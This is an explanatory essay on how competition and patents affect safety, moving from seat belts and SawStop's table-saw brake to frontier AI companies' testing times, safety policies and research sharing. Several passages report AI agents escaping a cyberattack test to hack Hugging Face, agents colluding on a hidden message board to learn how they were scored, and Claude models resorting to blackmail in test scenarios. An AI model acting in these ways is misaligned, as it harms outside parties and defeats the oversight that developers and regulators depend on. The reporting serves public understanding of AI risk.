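A bad treatment can harm companies that had no part in it. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disorder related to KJ Muldoon's, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA found that the researchers had treated him although his ammonia level was too high, and had not properly reported earlier side effects. The agency halted the university's other gene therapy trials, some companies suspended their own, and investors avoided the field for years.

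Reprogramming could suffer in the same way. Pete Williams, a neurobiologist in Melbourne who welcomes the ER-100 trial, told Ledford, "If this goes catastrophically wrong, it might screw us all in the future." An injury at an unregulated clinic could do similar damage if the public did not distinguish the clinic from a supervised trial. The clinic might lose a few customers and reopen under another name, while a careful company could lose its investors and years of work. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators responded to a similar shared risk by inspecting one another's plants. Longevity companies could inspect one another too, but a clinic in Próspera has little reason to let them in.

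## Seat belts and table saws: giving away or guarding a safety patent

Companies have a good argument for exclusive rights to a longevity drug, because proving that one works takes years of expensive trials. Simple safety devices are quicker to test. An engineer can learn a lot about a seat belt by crashing a few cars, and the inventor of a table saw that stops when it touches a finger first tested it on hot dogs. Volvo let every car maker copy its belt, while SawStop, a small American company, went to court to keep a rival's version of its saw off the market.

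### A belt anyone could copy

Some cars in the 1950s had two-point belts, which ran across the lap or diagonally across the chest. A lap belt left the upper body free to swing forward. The diagonal belt had its buckle beside the ribs, where it could injure soft organs in a crash. According to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, a relative of the company's president had died in a road accident partly because of faults in a two-point belt. In 1958 the president hired Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, to design a better belt.

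Bohlin combined a lap strap and a chest strap, which meet at a low anchor beside the seat and form a V pointing at the floor. The straps press on the pelvis and the rib cage, which can take the most force, and stay in place under load. The wearer can fasten them with one hand. An earlier three-point belt had been Y-shaped, and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office was unsure at first whether Bohlin's idea was new, according to its *Life-saving invention*. Volvo got its patent, and in August 1959 it delivered the first car with the belt as standard.

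Volvo let anyone use the design free of charge. A popular account quotes the company as saying the belt had more value as "a free life-saving tool" than as a source of profit, but Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, traced those words to a British car website in 2013. Priceonomics points out that sharing the design also suited Volvo's brand. The company sold cars, so it could give the design away and still profit from a reputation for safety.

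Few drivers were asking for belts. Ford advertised belts and padded dashboards in 1956, but the campaign failed, according to *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (Adler, 2017). Volvo's customers were sceptical too. In 1967 the company presented a study of a year's collisions involving its cars in Sweden, which found that belts reduced injuries by about 50% to 60%. Part of that reduction may have come from belt wearers driving more carefully, but NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, now gives a similar figure, saying that belts lower the risk of death in the front seat of a car by 45%.

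Fitting belts was easier than getting people to wear them. Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and made wearing them compulsory in 1976, at first without a fine. According to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, about 60% of people wore them until August 1984, when a fine of 40 marks raised the figure above 90%. The United States required belts in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one person in seven wore one. New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them in 1984, and most other states followed. By 2025 the national rate of belt use was 91.3%.

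Volvo's American patent dated from July 1962 and would have expired in 1979, after the 17 years the law then allowed. Most of the American rise in belt wearing came later and owed little to the free licence, and Germany's jump in 1984 came from a fine for not wearing one. The licence probably mattered more in the 1960s and 1970s, when governments were deciding what to require. Because it was free, car makers could not argue that a rule would make them pay a competitor, though they could still object that belts were costly or unpopular.

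Volvo Cars' *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50* estimates that the belt had saved well over a million lives worldwide by 2009, though Volvo's other article for the same anniversary says only "many hundreds of thousands". There are no worldwide statistics to check the estimate against. For the United States alone, NHTSA estimates that seat belts saved 374,276 lives between 1975 and 2017. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, separately calculated for the agency that safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Belts account for 329,715 of these, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). A million worldwide is therefore plausible for seat belts of all kinds, but these figures compare wearing a belt with not wearing one. The number of people alive because Volvo charged no royalty is unknown and must be much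 smaller.

### A saw that stops for fingers

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into the blade. In 1999 Steve Gass, an American patent lawyer and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, wondered whether he could stop the blade fast enough to save a finger.

His system puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood barely affects the signal, but a human body conducts electricity much better and changes it at once. The saw then jams a block of aluminium into the teeth, which stops the blade in less than five thousandths of a second, and the blade's own momentum pulls it down below the table. Afterwards, the owner has to replace the brake and usually the blade. In government tests, a SawStop saw cut between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres into an artificial finger moving at one metre per second. A cut that shallow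 in a real finger normally heals without surgery.

Gass and his partners showed the device at a trade fair in 2000 and spent several years trying to license it to the big manufacturers. In 2003 they promised to charge no more than 8% of a saw's wholesale price. The manufacturers objected to the royalty and the cost of the brake, and they worried that it might go off when nobody was in danger. Gass suspected that they also feared lawsuits, because once a safer saw was on sale, injured customers could argue that every saw should have been as safe. That fear proved reasonable in 2010, when a jury in Boston awarded $1.5 million to a man who had hurt his hand on a Ryobi saw without such a brake.

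Gass's group began selling its own saws in November 2004. The patents made this much less risky, since larger companies could otherwise have copied the brake as soon as it sold well. The company also produced evidence that the brake worked outside workshop demonstrations. By its own count, the brake had gone off more than 7,000 times without a severe injury.

Gass was offering the device to all the manufacturers in those early years, so exclusivity does not explain why they turned it down. A lower royalty might have persuaded some, but they would still have had to redesign their saws and charge more for them. In 2015 and 2016 the standards organisation UL proposed adding such systems to its voluntary standard for table saws, and the proposal failed both times. The industry preferred better blade guards, which the standard had required since 2010.

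The official injury figures do not suggest that the guards were enough. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's 2023 proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*, estimates that emergency departments treated 30,100 people for blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. A closer study of injuries in 2017 put the year's total at 26,500, including 2,800 amputations. Users have to take the guard off for some cuts and often leave it off. The manufacturers' own trade group found that more than half of the injured people whose saws had the new guards had removed them.

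### Keeping Bosch out

By 2015 another manufacturer, Bosch, wanted to sell a safer saw. It had developed the REAXX, which also detected skin electrically but used a small explosive charge to drop the blade below the table. In the same government tests it cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres deep, performing about as well as SawStop's saw.

SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. In January 2017 the commission ruled that Bosch had infringed two of SawStop's patents and barred it from importing and selling the REAXX. The companies settled in August 2018 on secret terms, but Bosch did not bring the saw back and later said it had no plans to.

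This is the clearest case in which guarding the patent worked against safety. Bosch, a large company, had a working device that American customers could no longer buy. No one can estimate how many fingers were lost as a result, because some of Bosch's customers would have bought a SawStop instead and others a cheaper saw with no brake. SawStop also had a fair complaint. It had taken the risk of building the first such saw after the industry declined to, and a giant competitor might have taken much of its market just as the saw was proving successful.

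### A safety rule that looked like a monopoly

Gass and his partners had asked the CPSC in 2003 to require this kind of protection on every table saw. The agency took up the request in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The proposal required that an artificial finger approaching the blade at one metre per second be cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres, but did not specify a technology.

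The CPSC expected the rule to prevent or lessen about 49,000 medically treated injuries a year, including those treated outside emergency departments. It estimated the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. But it also expected the price of the cheapest saws to more than double, to $400 or more. *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024), from the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, warned that most, if not all, small manufacturers would leave the market.

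Opponents also feared what SawStop would do once every manufacturer needed its technology. Gass had pledged the 8% limit and later promised to license to everyone once a rule took effect. Adler, who voted for the 2017 proposal, considered these promises enough, but the German company TTS bought SawStop that year. In *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop*, Feldman (2023), a commissioner who opposed the rule, quotes the head of TTS's American business as telling the agency in 2019 that he would not work out a licence until it no longer looked like "a futile exercise". Feldman took this as a sign that the company meant to exploit a monopoly.

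In February 2024, SawStop (2024) offered to give the public one patent, number 9,724,840, on the day a rule took effect. The company said that opponents had named this patent as their main obstacle, and it was not due to expire until 2033. But SawStop's owner held more than 100 patents, and in May 2024 SawStop sued Felder over three of the others. Felder is an Austrian company whose saw pulls the blade down before a hand touches it. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) argued that the lawsuit showed SawStop was a "gatekeeper" despite its offer.

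Feldman became acting chairman in January 2025. That September, the Federal Trade Commission recommended dropping the proposal, saying it would harm competition, and Federal Register (2025) records that the CPSC withdrew it on 29 September. As of 2026, the United States has no federal rule requiring these systems, and the CPSC would need a new proposal to create one. CPSC (2026) lists the withdrawal among its achievements as "Prevented a would-be table saw monopoly" and describes the rule as mandating a single patented technology.

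That description misstates the rule's text but is closer to the truth about the market. Besides SawStop, the CPSC had found two companies that had sold such saws in the United States: Bosch, which SawStop had shut out, and Felder, whose saw costs more than $25,000. Several SawStop patents have since expired, and Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that some companies now use cameras and AI to spot a hand near the blade. The monopoly would probably have weakened over time, but a manufacturer in 2024 could not safely assume it was free to build a cheap alternative.

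### Licences, buy-outs and earlier pledges

A compulsory licence lets other companies use a patent without the owner's consent, for a fee that a court or agency sets. The CPSC has no power to order one, so Congress would have had to pass a law. Congress did this in the Clean Air Act, which lets a court order licences for some patents that companies need to meet pollution limits. With a licence at 8%, Bosch would have paid SawStop $80 on a saw with a $1,000 wholesale price, and could have kept selling it. But the fee is hard to set, and Adler warned that negotiations over "fair" terms could keep the companies in court for years.

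Cheaper licences would have had less effect on the price of saws. In 2017 the CPSC's staff estimated that SawStop's fee would add $37 to $57 to the price of a typical bench saw, the smallest and cheapest kind. In its 2023 proposal, the CPSC estimated that bench saw prices could rise by up to $285 to $700 in total. Most of that increase comes from the brake, the sturdier saw needed to hold it, and weaker competition. A free patent would reduce only the part due to weaker competition. Adler also expected SawStop to bring out a bench saw for around $300, but in 2023 its cheapest model cost $900.

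The government could instead have bought the patents and opened them to everyone, much as Williams suggested for Celera's gene data. Adler estimated that royalties under a rule would be $30 million to $35 million a year. Ten years of royalties would total at most $350 million, less than four months of the rule's net benefit by the CPSC's lowest estimate. But most of that benefit would come from the rule. Buying the patents without a rule would have kept Bosch in the market, but manufacturers that did not want the device could have kept selling saws without it.

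SawStop could have made an earlier and firmer pledge at no cost to the public, binding itself and any later owner to license every necessary patent at a fixed fee. The CPSC could then have calculated the cost of the rule with more confidence, and the rule's opponents would have lost one of their best arguments. One commissioner who voted against the 2017 proposal also argued that consumers could already choose a safer saw, and many woodworkers objected to the price. SawStop's actual offer depended on the rule, so it did not help companies that wanted to sell safer saws voluntarily.

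Volvo could afford to be more generous because it made its money from cars, and a belt is just a few metres of strap and a buckle. SawStop had little to sell except the brake and the saws built around it, so it might not have survived if it had given everything away in 2004. Still, the comparison suggests that the best time to open a safety patent is before a government decides whether to make the device compulsory.

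### When strangers get hurt

Seat belts and saw brakes mainly protect the person who buys them. A woodworker worried about his fingers can buy a SawStop for $900, even if the patent raises the price. Other people bear some of the cost of his accident through insurance premiums and taxes. Adler estimated their share at roughly $1 billion of the $4 billion annual total.

Suppose table saws occasionally threw their blades into the house next door instead of injuring their users. The neighbours could not protect themselves by buying a better saw, and most woodworkers would have little reason to pay for one. Each customer who kept a cheap saw because of the patent would endanger somebody else, so exclusivity would do more harm than it does now. Giving the patent away would not solve the problem, because the safer saw would still cost more to make. The neighbours would need a rule or a subsidy,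 and a patent owner would harm them most by giving politicians a reason to reject the rule.

The two devices are little help in deciding whether dangerous knowledge should stay secret. Nobody can use a seat belt or a saw brake to build a weapon. Both companies also published their methods in their patents, whereas an AI company can keep a safety method secret.

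## AI companies: release dates, safety tests and safety promises

The buyer of an AI model cannot see how carefully its maker tested it. Outsiders depend on what the company publishes, leaks and court proceedings. The evidence on frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time, therefore mixes established facts with allegations. The claim that competition caused a particular lapse is usually an inference.

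Many experts already believe that competition between AI developers makes unsafe releases more likely. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. Competition between developers scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest score. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. With practical precautions, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%. But the survey defined this risk as competition that makes unsafe releases more likely, so the experts were judging how much harm that effect might do, and their answers are not evidence that it exists.

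### From months to days

The best-known report of shortened safety testing is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), which drew on eight people familiar with the company's tests. OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4, released in 2023. By 2025 it was giving evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing.

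METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had three weeks to test an earlier version of OpenAI's o3 model. It warned that more thorough tests would probably reveal further abilities or risks. According to Swan's *Safety Versus Profits*, OpenAI replied that the version it gave to testers was "basically identical" to the one it released.

OpenAI said its tests were shorter because it had automated many of them. Four days after the newspaper's report, it published a new safety policy that relies on automated tests for frequent releases, with occasional deeper studies. The explanation is partly reasonable, since testers in 2023 had to invent many of their methods, while a company can rerun an existing test in hours. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and experts searching for new ones still need time.

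City AM linked the haste to competition from Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, while a current tester said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Strong demand could also hurry a monopolist, though a monopolist would risk less by making customers wait. Competition is a plausible cause of the shorter tests, but the report does not separate its effect from that of demand or automation.

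In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company brought forward the release of its GPT-4o model to beat Google and squeezed months of safety tests into one week. OpenAI did present the model on 13 May 2024, the day before a big Google event. It remains unproven that OpenAI chose the date for that reason, or that longer tests would have made any difference to their son. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death.

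Companies have also released models without the safety report that normally accompanies them. In 2025, Swan notes, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, Meta's report on Llama 4 was vague, and xAI had published none for Grok 3. OpenAI produced none for GPT-4.1, saying that the model was not at the cutting edge. A missing report does not prove that a company skipped the tests, but a company that releases a model before its report has put the launch date ahead of telling the public about the risks. Competition may explain this, but the company may also simply care little about such reports, which were voluntary in the United States at the time.

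### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It used agents, AI systems that pursue a goal with little human direction, and meant to keep them in an isolated environment. About 700 got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

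OpenAI has admitted that the agents bypassed its controls. California sued the company on 16 November 2026. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorney general accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of deceiving the public about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

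California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices whether or not a company has rivals. The main allegations concern weak safeguards, poor monitoring and misleading statements, not a rush to beat a competitor. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at his own company. The break-in does not show whether competition is pushing all of them to neglect containment or whether containment is hard for everyone.

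The damage occurred during a safety test, so a longer round of tests before release would not have prevented it. OpenAI needed to isolate the test better. The victim was another company, which makes the damage an externality, and a lawsuit is one way to make OpenAI pay for it. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer the company misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and a judge to order changes in how it works.

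### When a rival drops a safeguard

A company's safety policy usually lists dangerous abilities, the tests for them and the safeguards required for a model that has them. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires strong protection against misuse before the company releases a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allow each company to take its rivals' behaviour into account.

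| Policy | What a careless rival changes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for the dangerous ability in question | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic's promises to delay a highly capable model may no longer apply | It keeps some safeguards whatever others do, and may still choose to pause |
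| Google, April 2026 | Google may conclude that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" | This applies to misuse of a released model, though Google may also judge its protection against theft by what others do |

OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has released a comparable model without comparable safeguards, and it governs how strong OpenAI's own safeguards must be. This is narrower than some accounts suggest. Swan, for example, writes that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one.

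An invented example illustrates the reasoning behind such clauses. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with a weapon, and only one company has a model that could give it. The company's safeguards stop all 100. A rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and 90 of the 100 switch to it. The first company's safeguards now stop only the other ten, who cannot or will not use the rival's model. The safeguards still cost as much as before and still annoy some honest customers, but they prevent only a tenth as much harm.

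The objection is that each clause can trigger the next. If the first company drops its safeguards, a third company will see two models without safeguards on the market and may decide that its own stop hardly anyone. Each step looks defensible because it adds little harm. The steps are also hard to reverse, because a company that restores its safeguards alone achieves almost nothing while the other two models remain available.

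OpenAI's conditions would slow this down. Ten more people with access to a weapon might well count as a meaningful increase in risk, and OpenAI must also stay more careful than the rival that provoked the change. If every company followed the second condition, they could not keep undercutting one another, but they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, which might be a newcomer with little to lose. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. Google's wording is looser, since it treats rivals' unprotected models as one consideration among several and does not require Google to be more careful than those rivals.

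### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic could revise the commitment, and had said that it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones.

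In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment with two lists. The first contains measures the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Two of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could do the work of all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that its own is safe. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful, it will wait until it is as careful as they are. Neither promise would apply if three rivals were close behind and only two of them were careful.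 Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations.

Anthropic argues that danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Google also says that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

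The argument is strongest for safeguards against misuse, because an attacker can pick the least protected model. It is weaker for accidents inside a company. If OpenAI had contained its agents in July, Hugging Face would have been safer whatever Google or Anthropic did. Every company can also tell itself that it is the careful one and must stay ahead. The models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and of Gan differ on how far rivals slow down when one company does.

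This change has the best-documented link to competition of all the evidence here, because Anthropic itself attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic (2026) also gives other reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. It cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also had an incentive to emphasize competition, since blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a promise had become too hard to keep. By its own account, the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while others race on, had not yet arisen when it made the change.

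Critics were divided over Anthropic's revised policy. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

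A company can weaken its safety promises without weakening its safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing protections against help with biological weapons, and it also went further than its promises required. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants, so customers, rivals and governments cannot plan around it as they could around a promise.

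### Copying good practice

Companies copy each other's safety measures as well as their excuses. Within months of Anthropic publishing the first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies, none of them Chinese, that had published policies before the 2026 revisions, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew partly on Meta's policy in setting its criteria for which dangers to track.

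Commercial rivalry may have driven a race to the top in safety policies, but governments were also pressing for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, which probably explains many of the later ones. There is little sign that any company lost customers for lack of a policy. Lawmakers were able to build on the early policies, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company that stops copying its rivals will therefore still have to meet a legal minimum, at least for disclosure.

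The policies also changed what some companies did. To meet its own standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It began using them in May 2025, and says that the cost was reasonable and that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. Since February 2026 it has had to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. These reports are more useful than a general promise because they describe the safeguards in place, but Anthropic writes them itself and can leave out sensitive details. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis of the latest Google policy, finds that this policy also relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

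The best-known independent ratings of AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI and asks outside experts to grade the developers. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic's overall grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind's from D+ to C. This suggests some progress, but the institute changed its questions and its panel between editions, and a company can gain marks by publishing more about what it already does. No company got more than a D in either 2025 edition for its plans to control AI as capable as humans. Competition over safety had improved paperwork and ordinary safeguards much more than preparation for the largest danger.

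### What customers pay for

Businesses that buy AI want it to give correct answers, keep their data private and avoid embarrassing them. Developers can lose sales by failing at any of these, so the large ones advertise low error rates and promise not to train on business customers' data by default. Refusing obvious misuse also helps sales, up to a point, because few companies want their brand on a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb. But developers lose sales if their filters also block legitimate work by chemists and biologists, so they have more commercial reason to block the crudest requests than to build a filter that would stop an expert attacker.

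Insurers also press companies to make their AI reliable. In late 2025 some large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude losses caused by AI from ordinary business policies. A firm that wants cover may have to show that its AI is reliable, and some specialist insurers audit an AI agent before they will insure it. But an insurer checks for losses it might have to pay, so it has little reason to ask about a catastrophe far larger than the policy's limit.

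Customers have even less reason to reward precautions that protect other people. OpenAI said that the July incident did not affect its customers' data, its products or their availability. If so, its customers had no practical reason to leave, even though its agents had broken into another company. Customers also have little reason to reward tests that take months to find a rare danger, or measures to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. They cannot easily check either one, and, as with the $10 safety feature, most of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product.

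Amodei (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from inside the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic's strategy was to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety. Amodei keeps that aim but argues that it is no longer enough, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of agents can go wrong together. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

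Amodei therefore wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and he wants governments to require the same of its rivals. Evaluators could then examine the aspects of safety that customers cannot see. He argues that limits on speed need agreement between companies and eventually between countries. Because he runs one of the competitors, he has an interest in rules that bind everyone, which would spare Anthropic the disadvantage of being careful alone. Removing that disadvantage is also the purpose of a common rule.

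The companies' behaviour shows how strong that problem is. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that in June 2026 both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, and within the same fortnight both released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public. Companies might act this way if they sincerely wanted a slower race but could not trust each other to slow down, or if they wanted to look responsible while they raced.

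## AI safety methods: published, shared or kept

A company that cannot persuade its rivals to slow down may still be able to make them safer by telling them what it knows about safety. AI companies publish much of this knowledge, share some of it privately and keep the rest secret. Some safety researchers think keeping any of it secret for commercial gain is self-defeating.

### Why a safety secret may not protect its owner

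Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would ruin all five. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. One company then finds a method that cuts its own chance to 2%. If it keeps the method to itself, the overall chance falls only to 36%, because the other four are as dangerous as before. If all five use it, the overall chance falls to 10%. The owner is much safer if it gives the method away.

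This assumes that the rivals would use it. They probably would if it had few drawbacks, but some safety methods make a model slower or more annoying to use, and a company that already cuts corners may ignore even methods with no drawbacks. In Gan's model, racing companies also offset part of any gain in safety by going faster.

Secrecy wastes work, since several teams may solve the same problem without knowing it, and it keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, suggests that safety work may need outside criticism more than capability work does. If a developer overrates its model's abilities, the model soon fails at its tasks, but a developer that overrates its model's safety may see no sign of the error until there is an accident.

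Exclusive ownership of a safety method can also hinder regulation, because the owner looks self-serving when it supports a rule that requires the method, as SawStop found.

### How much do companies withhold?

Critics use the term "safety hoarding" when a company holds back safety research for commercial reasons. The company might want to be the only one that can advertise a safe model, or the only one ready for a new rule. It may also fear bad publicity. After Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude models had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, some researchers complained that the press had punished the company for being open.

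Sceptics reply that keeping safety methods secret would often bring in little money, because customers have little reason to pay extra for a supplier that is less likely to cause a global catastrophe. The incentive for secrecy is stronger when a method also prevents everyday failures, such as an AI agent running up bills on tasks nobody asked for. Much work probably goes unpublished simply because writing a paper takes time and many improvements are small.

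There is little evidence of how much AI safety work companies withhold, because outsiders cannot see it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former OpenAI staff have described growing obstacles to publication, while Anthropic researchers have said that they are generally free to publish but do not always find it worth the time. The signs of withholding are clearer in the car industry. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) concluded that makers of self-driving cars keep crash data private partly because they see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

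*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identified 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Using human feedback better in training | 31 |
| Working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour in unusual situations | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
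| Five smaller topics, including honesty and power-seeking | 11 |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling AI systems that may have harmful goals | 0 |

The largest group of papers, on training with human feedback, is also among the most useful commercially, because this training makes a model more helpful. The absence of papers on how AI systems interact looks worse now, since two years later hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. But the count covers only published papers, so it cannot show whether the companies neglected a topic or kept their results private. Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to study interactions between AI systems, and thought that progress might depend on governments, charities or universities.

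### Reasons to keep something back

Some safety methods also make a model more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. A company that publishes an improvement of this kind may help its rivals build models that are both safer and more capable.

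Some details of safety methods would help attackers if published. A company can safely reveal that it screens conversations for help with biological weapons, but a list of questions that get past the screen would mainly help people seeking to make such weapons.

Openness may also weaken the incentive to do the research, as Arrow feared, but Bostrom lists several rewards that remain. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a lead for a while. A company that does its own research can make better use of other people's. Good researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. These rewards favour work that makes an interesting paper, and may do little to encourage dull, expensive testing.

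Bostrom's main worry is that openness shrinks the leader's head start. If an advanced AI needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished, a company with a year's lead can do this work and still be first. But if the company has published its algorithms and code all along, its rivals may be only weeks behind, and one of them would overtake it during those six months. Openness also brings more developers close to the front. If each has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

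Gan's model has the opposite result, because companies that publish every finding immediately have no lead to race for. Bostrom agrees that developers have less reason to hurry if they expect to share the benefits whoever wins. But a company's promise to share isn't believable if it can stop publishing at the critical moment. Openness would therefore have the effect Gan describes only if it lasted until the end of the race. The big American companies already reveal less about their best models than they did when Bostrom wrote.

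This worry concerns algorithms and code. Bostrom writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. He also favours openness about a company's goals and governance. He is less sure about openness on how capable its models are, because it helps governments prepare but might intensify the race.

### Paying a rival not to race

A leader could also offer its knowledge in exchange for a rival's cooperation. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model two countries pursuing an AI breakthrough. The country that is behind agrees to stop its research. In return, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays the same, and the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. If either country breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

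In one of their examples, research costs a country 1 per period and gives it a 40% chance of a discovery. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a country that has it alone, or 0.45 to each if both have it. Each discovery that goes beyond what either country knew has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, after which the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Accidents reduce each country's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period for each country doing research. A payoff is worth 5% less for each period it is delayed.

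Solving the model with these numbers gives the results below. The last two columns show how much each country gains by keeping the deal rather than breaking it.

| Leader is ahead by | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | −4.1 | +3.3 |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 |

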